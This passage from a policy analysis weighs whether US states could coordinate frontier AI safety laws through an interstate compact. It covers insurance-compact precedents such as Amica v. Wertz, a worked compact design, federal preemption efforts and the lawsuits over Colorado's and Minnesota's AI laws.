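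The nurse licensing compact probably did little because the barrier it removed was low. A nurse could already get a license in a second state within about six weeks, for at most about $250, and usually without retaking the exam. The surveys and hospital records that DePasquale and Stange examined did not cover nursing by phone or video, where the compact may have helped most.

The frontier AI laws in the three states already overlap so much that a compact among those states would save a large developer little. The gains would have to come from bringing in other states and keeping the rules aligned.

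### A license and a product

Licensure compacts are a poor model for AI in that they recognize a person's license, while an AI safety rule governs a product and the company that makes it.

Joining the nurse compact lets a state's nurses work in other member states. AI companies can already offer frontier models across state lines without any state's permission, and an AI compact would mostly impose duties on companies in other states. A legislature would therefore have much less to offer its own voters for joining.

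Under the nurse licensing compact, each nurse has one home state, which issues the license and can revoke it. An AI compact could give that role to the state where the developer has its headquarters, but California would then enforce the rules against most of the industry on behalf of the other members. Otherwise, every member could sue over the same incident, and the compact would have to decide which state goes first.

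### The insurance compact

A closer precedent is the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact, which governs products, namely life insurance, annuities, disability income insurance and long-term care insurance. A joint commission, with one seat for each member state, writes uniform standards for what these policies may say. An insurer can submit a policy to the commission once and, if the commission approves it, sell the policy in every member state that follows the standard. Insurers can still file separately with each state's insurance department.

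A standard needs the votes of two-thirds of the members and then has the force of law in all of them. A state can opt out of a single standard, by statute or by a regulation of its insurance department, and stay in the compact. This makes joining less risky but makes the rules somewhat less uniform.

More than 40 states belonged to the insurance compact in 2020, according to a lawyer quoted in *Supreme Court Issues Life Insurance Opinion* (Folker, 2020). The compact had attracted most states by offering companies a single filing, but it too had failed to attract California and New York, the two largest states with frontier AI laws.

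### Amica v. Wertz

Martin Fisher bought a $500,000 life insurance policy from Amica in January 2014 and named Michael Wertz as the beneficiary. The policy followed the commission's standard, which let insurers refuse to pay if the customer died by suicide within two years. A Colorado statute allows that refusal only in the first year. Fisher died by suicide in March 2015, just under fourteen months after buying the policy. Amica refused to pay, and the court had to decide whether the commission's standard could override the statute.

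A federal trial court ruled for Amica, finding "to its surprise" that Colorado's legislature could let an agency change a statute. On appeal, the federal court referred the question to the Colorado Supreme Court, which unanimously answered no in *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020). Under the state constitution, only the legislature can make law. It may let an agency fill in details but not override a statute, and the justices saw no reason to give an interstate commission more power than a state agency.

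Amica argued that Colorado could have opted out of the standard. The justices replied that the commission might adopt a standard while the legislature was out of session, and that opting out would apply only to the future. They also found it irrelevant that Colorado's insurance commissioner sat on the commission and might have voted for the standard.

Congressional consent turns a compact into federal law and could have changed the result, but the justices treated the insurance compact as unapproved. The Insurance Compact (2022) maintains that Congress consented in 2006, though its governance committee still drafted amendments to address the conflict over suicide exclusions.

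The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *Interstate Insurance Compact Dealt Blow in Colorado Decision* (2020), called the ruling a "serious blow" that put the compact's standards in question, at least in Colorado. The holding applies only where a commission rule contradicts a Colorado statute, and courts in other states don't have to follow it. But the reasoning rests on the separation of powers, which most state constitutions share.

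Suppose Illinois joined an AI compact without repealing its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and the commission then set a deadline of 15 days. If Illinois courts agreed with Colorado's, the 72-hour statute would prevail. The commission therefore could not make rules uniform among members that kept conflicting older laws.

Licensure compacts usually avoid conflicts with state law by deferring to it, as the physician assistant compact does on medical services. An AI compact could not do that and still produce one standard, so its drafters would have to prevent conflicts in advance.

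### How many people a compact would cover

The shares below use the 2020 census. The seven states added to the original three are a guess at likely members. Each has enacted or considered frontier AI provisions or, like Colorado, Oregon and Washington, passed detailed laws on other kinds of AI.

| Group | Population | Share of US |
|---|---|---|
| California | 39.5 million | 11.9% |
| New York | 20.2 million | 6.1% |
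| Illinois | 12.8 million | 3.9% |
| All three | 72.6 million | 21.9% |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Massachusetts, Michigan, Oregon, Virginia, Washington | 47.1 million | 14.2% |
| Ten-state compact | 119.6 million | 36.1% |
| For comparison, the ten smallest states | 9.5 million | 2.9% |

Adding seven states would increase the covered population by about two-thirds but would change developers' behavior much less, since they already have to meet California's requirements.

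Past compacts suggest roughly how long it would take ten states to join an AI compact. The nursing boards' association spent about two years drafting its first text. An AI compact could start from the existing frontier laws, so this estimate assumes that drafting begins in January 2027 and takes one year. Legislatures would then first see the text in their 2028 sessions. If states joined as quickly as they joined the physicians' compact, nine would join in about a year and the tenth by 2029. At the pace of the psychologists' compact, the seventh state would join only in 2032 and the tenth probably a year later.

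A compact also needs time to start operating after it takes effect. The physician assistant compact is expected to be fully operational about three years after taking effect. Massachusetts signed the nurse compact in November 2024 and aims to implement it in May 2027, according to the Massachusetts Board of Registration in Nursing's *The Nurse Licensure Compact (NLC)*. Much of that delay comes from federal background checks and software for issuing licenses, which an AI compact would not need. If a year were enough to appoint a commission and adopt its first rules, a ten-state AI compact would be operating sometime between 2030 and 2034.

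### A worked design

| Question | Usual practice in licensure compacts | Possible AI compact |
|---|---|---|
| Text | New model written for the profession | Illinois's duties, with existing frontier laws repealed on joining |
| Activation | A fixed number of states, often seven | Five states with at least 25% of the US population |
| Votes | One per state | A majority of states that also has a majority of members' population |
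| Money | Small state dues and license fees | State dues at first, then fees on large developers |
| Changing details | 30 days' notice and a majority vote | The same, after a published technical finding |
| Changing basic duties | Every legislature passes a new text | The same |
| Leaving | 180 days | One year |

If the compact's text used the duties in Illinois's law, the most demanding of the three frontier laws, no founding member would have to weaken its rules. California would have to accept the 72-hour deadline and the yearly audits. Each state's joining bill would repeal its own frontier statute, so no older law would conflict with a commission rule.

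**Activation.** The compact on presidential elections takes effect only when its members hold 270 electoral votes, regardless of the number of states. A population threshold would work the same way for an AI compact. California, New York and Illinois, with 21.9 percent of the US population, could not activate it alone, but adding Massachusetts and Washington would bring them to 26.3 percent. California could not block activation by staying out, because Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania together have just over 25 percent and would need only one more state.

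**Votes.** The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to the School Psychologist Interstate Licensure Compact* (2025), like the teacher compact, gives each state one vote. In an AI compact, the head of the office that receives incident reports could cast it. If a rule needed only a majority of states, the six least populous of the ten members could pass one with 31 percent of the members' population. Also requiring the states in favor to have a majority of that population would prevent this. California and New York together have 49.9 percent of it, which is just short of enough to block a rule, and they could not pass one by themselves.

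The nurse commission collected $207,000 from its members in fiscal 2025 and relies on three staff supplied by the nursing boards' association. An AI commission would need people who can judge the quality of an audit. If it hired 20 specialists at $300,000 each, including benefits, and spent another $4 million on computing, security and lawyers, its budget would be $10 million a year, two-thirds of CAISI's. If the ten states split that by population, each would pay about 8 cents per resident, or $3.3 million for California and $300,000 for Connecticut.

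Fees on large developers could replace those dues later. If ten developers were large enough to pay, each would owe $1 million a year, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. New York already plans to charge large developers for its AI office. A commission that depends on the companies it regulates has a reason to go easy on them, so the fee should be a fixed sum they can't negotiate. The Kentucky text also lets a commission accept gifts and donations, subject to a conflict-of-interest rule. An AI compact should forbid gifts from developers outright.

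In *Wertz*, the justices left room for a commission to update numbers if the statute says how. They approved of an earlier Colorado case in which a highway department could change speed limits because the statute required a traffic study and a finding that the new limit was reasonable and safe. An AI compact could similarly set its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations "or another number that the commission adopts" after publishing evidence that models above that number can cause a catastrophe.

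Suppose researchers showed that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations was as dangerous as today's largest models. The commission could change the threshold in about three months, taking 30 days to publish its finding, giving 30 days' notice of the new threshold, voting, and putting the rule into effect 30 days later. Ten legislatures would need at least one session, and perhaps two, to make the same change. The physician assistant compact also allows emergency rules, which an AI commission might use after a serious incident.

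If states had to give a year's notice before leaving, a departing state would stay in the compact for one full audit. If California left the ten-state compact, the other nine would have 24.2 percent of the US population, slightly below the level needed to activate it. The compact should say that its rules would stay in force in that case, leaving the remaining legislatures to decide what to do next. Otherwise, California could end the compact for everyone by repealing its own law.

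### Objections and the best replies

The most damaging objection to a compact is the delay. The estimate is 2030 to 2034, and AI changes within months. A compact that takes effect in 2032 can't help with decisions that Congress and the developers will make in 2027. Supporters can reply that the three frontier laws would stay in force while legislatures considered the compact, so the delay would leave no gap in the rules. A threat from Washington might also speed up adoption. In testimony recorded by CalMatters, Dan Logsdon, whose organization helps states write licensure compacts, told California legislators that those compacts were "an outgrowth" of federal scrutiny of state licensing.

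California and New York have refused every licensure compact, but this is a smaller obstacle than it looks because their reasons mostly don't apply to an AI safety compact. Unions feared that the nurse compact would lower California's standards to those of weaker states, whereas an AI compact built on Illinois's law would raise other states' standards. All three frontier states have also joined the compact on presidential elections, so they are willing to sign one when it serves their aims. These arguments hold for New York and Illinois, but less well for California, which would be sharing control of an industry it now regulates alone. Voting by population would only partly make up for that.

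A commission would also be less accountable than a legislature. Oregon voters could not remove a Virginia delegate who had voted for a rule that binds Oregon. Courts could review the rule, but six of the ten members' legislatures would have to agree to void it. Narrow powers would be a better safeguard. If the commission could only adjust thresholds, forms and audit standards, within limits that elected legislators had set, it would have about as much discretion as an ordinary state agency. It would also be much more likely to survive a case like *Wertz*.

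States already do technical regulation under federal supervision, which weakens Thierer's objection that they lack expertise. In September 2026 Indiana became the 41st state to take over the licensing of radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (*Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight*, 2026). The state will oversee about 213 licenses at hospitals, universities and factories. The commission first checked that Indiana's program met its standards, and will keep reviewing it. Governor Mike Braun, who helps lead the governors' group on AI, signed the agreement.

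The example also has a limit for frontier AI, because the federal government lets states regulate hospital isotopes but regulates nuclear reactors itself. Someone who thinks a frontier model is more like a reactor would want the federal government to regulate it too.

A compact's commission could not get classified information just by hiring good staff. The federal government sponsors security clearances for some state officials, and CAISI could tell the commission whether a model had passed a test without revealing the test. But both depend on federal cooperation, which the current administration has little reason to offer to states it wants out of AI regulation. Most of the commission's work would not need classified information, since it would be auditing companies against their own published frameworks. Without that information, though, the commission could not judge for itself whether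 a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

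## Whether coordinated state laws can withstand federal action

Congress can preempt state laws whether or not they match, because the Supremacy Clause makes no exception for rules that states share. The president and the courts have narrower powers over state law, so coordination can do more to protect states from them.

### What coordination changes in Congress

A preemptive statute would also displace a compact that lacked congressional consent. A compact with consent is federal law, so a clause displacing "state law" might not apply to it, and courts are reluctant to find that Congress repealed its own statute without saying so. Congress could still override the compact by naming it. Congress approved a compact between Virginia and Kentucky that kept the Ohio River open to navigation, and later authorized a bridge that obstructed the river. The Supreme Court upheld the bridge in *Pennsylvania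 v. Wheeling and Belmont Bridge Co.* (1856).

Matching laws could still weaken the political case for preemption. *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department memo in which the Attorney General set up the task force to sue states, criticizes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes." That objection is much weaker if a developer can satisfy every state with one safety framework.

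But when other states copy laws like New York's RAISE Act, they strengthen the complaint that a few states govern everyone else. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, wrote that the act makes New York a "de facto national regulator," according to S&P Global.

Matching state laws also give Congress a text to adopt. Congress declined to pass a moratorium twice in 2025, first in the budget bill and then in the annual defense bill (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State*, 2026). Senator Blackburn had objected to the first because it offered no federal protections in return. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids that objection by turning the states' own duties into federal ones. Because all three state laws cover the same subjects, its sponsors could also describe the laws they wanted to displace in one short clause. Matching laws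 therefore probably make preemption easier to pass but also strengthen the federal rule that replaces them.

The chatbot laws suggest that public support protects state rules better than uniformity does. The twelve laws differ in which products they cover, yet Trump's order, the White House framework and the FRONTIER Act all leave room for state rules that protect children. The three frontier laws are much more alike, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors aimed its preemption clause at them.

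### The Congress that takes office in January 2027

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Republicans could try to attach preemption to a year-end bill before they lose control, but that failed in 2025 and would still need Democratic votes in the Senate.

The version that Trahan outlined in November would set only a federal minimum. If the act required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, New York and Illinois could keep their deadlines, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. Congress would align the three laws without any of the state legislatures having to act.

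Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Trump's veto is the main obstacle to a standard, since an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democratic leaders have little reason to bring a bill based on Trump's framework to a vote. The most likely results before 2029 are therefore no federal statute, or a narrow one on frontier developers that leaves states some room to legislate. Either would give states at least two more years to coordinate.

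### What the executive order has produced

An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the December 2025 order relies on the Commerce Department to flag a state law, the Justice Department to sue, and a court to block the law. Agencies have fully carried out few of the order's instructions.

| Instruction | Due | Result |
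|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9. The department has since joined one suit and filed a statement in another |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | March 11 | Overdue on April 24 |
| Conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11 | Overdue on April 24 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on preemption | March 11 | Proposed on July 1 |
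| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in April |
| Proposed legislation | No fixed date | Four-page framework on March 20 |

The April entries come from Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's November 29 account of the year's federal moves does not include the Commerce Department's list, so the department had probably still not published it.

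The Justice Department acted against Colorado without waiting for the list. Colorado's AI law was the only state AI law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In November the department created another AI task force to coordinate its enforcement against the misuse of AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

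The order told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs," according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In its proposed statement, the commission says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC objected that the FTC cannot preempt state law. EPIC is right about this statement because, unlike a regulation, it would not have the force of law.

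The proposal also came after Colorado had repealed the law it targets, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The frontier safety laws would be poor targets in its place because they don't require developers to change what a model tells users, and their interoperability clauses would make it harder to show that they conflict with federal rules.

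The FCC regulates communications by wire, radio, satellite and cable, and no statute clearly gives it power over AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out the agency's attempt to bar all state net neutrality rules, because the agency could not preempt states where it lacked authority to regulate. An FCC disclosure standard for AI developers would probably face the same objection.

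Broadband money is potentially the strongest leverage the order created over states. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that about $20 billion was on hold in June 2026. The head of the agency that runs the program promised guidance that summer. States were still waiting for answers on September 30, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that Congress must state the conditions on a grant clearly and that they must relate to the program's purpose. A state could argue that Congress never tied broadband grants to AI law.

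California's dispute over other conditions shows how a state might respond. In November it accepted its $1.4 billion in BEAD funding, about $35 per resident, but insisted on its right to enforce net neutrality and its rules on basic phone service (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Two days later, federal officials still held to their terms (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

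Matching laws would make it politically harder for the federal government to withhold broadband money, since a condition that covered ten states would anger ten congressional delegations. But each state could still take the money and quietly amend its own law.

Informal pressure may have more effect than any of these measures. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. Conversations with legislators can't be challenged in court. The sponsors in California, New York and Illinois would also most need to recruit Republican-led states, since their own states are all Democratic.

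### Lawsuits over state AI laws

In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the state's 2024 law on high-risk AI. The complaint made six constitutional claims, mainly under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

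Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, alleging that the law violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The department had to rely on the Constitution because the order gives it no ground to sue. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues at Jenner & Block thought the move could encourage challenges to other states' laws.

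In a joint motion, Weiser agreed that the state would not enforce the 2024 act or any replacement until it had finished writing rules, StateScoop reported. On April 27 a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to make that request.

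The pause could continue after Colorado's replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027. If the state adopted final rules on December 15, 2026, xAI would have until January 12 to seek an injunction. If a judge then ruled on March 1, and if the protection extends to the replacement law, Colorado could not penalize violations that occurred before March 16. The state had scheduled a hearing on its proposed rules for October 26, and the suit was still pending that month (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

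The repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Colorado dropped the duty of reasonable care, which was central to the Justice Department's complaint. No court has decided whether the 2024 law was constitutional, so opponents of other states' laws cannot cite the case as precedent. xAI and the department still got much of what they wanted within about five weeks. But the lawsuit probably only sped up the repeal, because legislators had been trying to amend the law since 2025 and Governor Polis had publicly supported the federal moratorium.

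Minnesota chose to defend its law, which bars websites and apps from letting users make fake nude images of people with AI. Penalties run up to $500,000, and the law applies even if the company did not know what a user was doing. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed a statement that took no position on an injunction but warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

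On September 4, the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after it passed to sue, and the company appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge did not consider whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, so the ruling gives little indication of how other AI laws will fare.

In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. The judge found that one violated the First Amendment and the other conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Existing federal law can therefore displace some state AI rules without a new act of Congress.

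A challenge to the frontier laws would probably also rest on the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. A safety framework differs because most of it describes a company's own tests and security measures, and courts give states more room to require factual disclosures about a product. But a company must also explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable, and a court could treat that explanation as opinion. If the Supreme Court struck down that duty in California's law, the same duty in New York's and Illinois's laws would also be invalid.

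### Pork, AI and the dormant Commerce Clause

Unlike the First Amendment, which also limits Congress, the dormant Commerce Clause limits only the states. Under this doctrine, courts usually strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses. They strike down a neutral law only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

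The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's animal-welfare law on pork. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, nearly all of it from other states. Pork producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state producers, but argued that courts should strike down almost any state law that in practice controls business in other states. All nine justices rejected that argument.

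The producers also argued that the burden on them was excessive. They lost that claim 5–4, and the justices in the majority did not agree on why.

| Justices | Could a court weigh the burden against the benefit? | Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No, because the law's moral benefits could not be compared with economic costs | No |
| Barrett | No, for the same reason | Yes |
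| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson (dissenting) | Yes | Yes |

Someone challenging an AI law would need the votes of the four dissenters and one more justice, who could be Barrett. A court can't easily weigh animal welfare against dollars, but a frontier safety law aims to prevent deaths and property damage, which are easier to compare with the cost of compliance. The court could still find that the benefits are greater, because preventing a catastrophe is worth far more than the cost of a framework and an audit.

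Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm, argues that state rules on how developers build models impose nationwide costs that outweigh their benefits in one state. It wants Congress to govern model development and states to police harmful uses. Frazier, who has written with Thierer for R Street, contrasts AI labs with pig farmers, who can raise some animals separately for California.

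This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the pork producers made nearly the same argument and lost to California. They said that different cuts from one pig end up in many states, so many farmers would have to raise every pig to California's standard. The contrast would matter more in a case against a state that dictated how developers train their models, which the frontier laws do not do.

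Coordination helps protect state laws against challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so the same equipment could not be legal in both states. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law, although it was a neutral safety rule. A developer could cite *Bibb* if California and Illinois required incompatible safety frameworks, but it cannot do so while their frameworks match. A compact would keep them matching after later amendments, but it must not favor its own members, for example by charging their developers lower fees, because that would invite a claim of discrimination.

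### Matching laws and compacts compared

| Federal action | Matching laws | Compact without consent | Compact with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute displacing state law | Displaced | Displaced | Probably survives unless Congress names it |
| Agency rule backed by a statute | Displaced if it conflicts | Displaced if it conflicts | A court must reconcile two federal laws |
| Funding conditions | Each state can amend its law to get the money | A state must leave the compact or persuade the others to amend it | Same, but the condition is harder to defend against a law Congress approved |
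| First Amendment or equal protection suit | No special protection | No special protection | No special protection |
| Dormant Commerce Clause suit | Safer than conflicting laws | Safer still, if it treats outsiders equally | Mostly immune |

A compact would also affect how states settle lawsuits. Weiser could promise not to enforce Colorado's act because no other state had a legal stake in it. If Colorado had belonged to an AI compact modeled on the one for physician assistants, the other members could have declared it in default, and the compact's commission could have sued to restore enforcement. The Justice Department would then have gained less from settling with one reluctant state. But a governor who foresaw such a lawsuit might not join.
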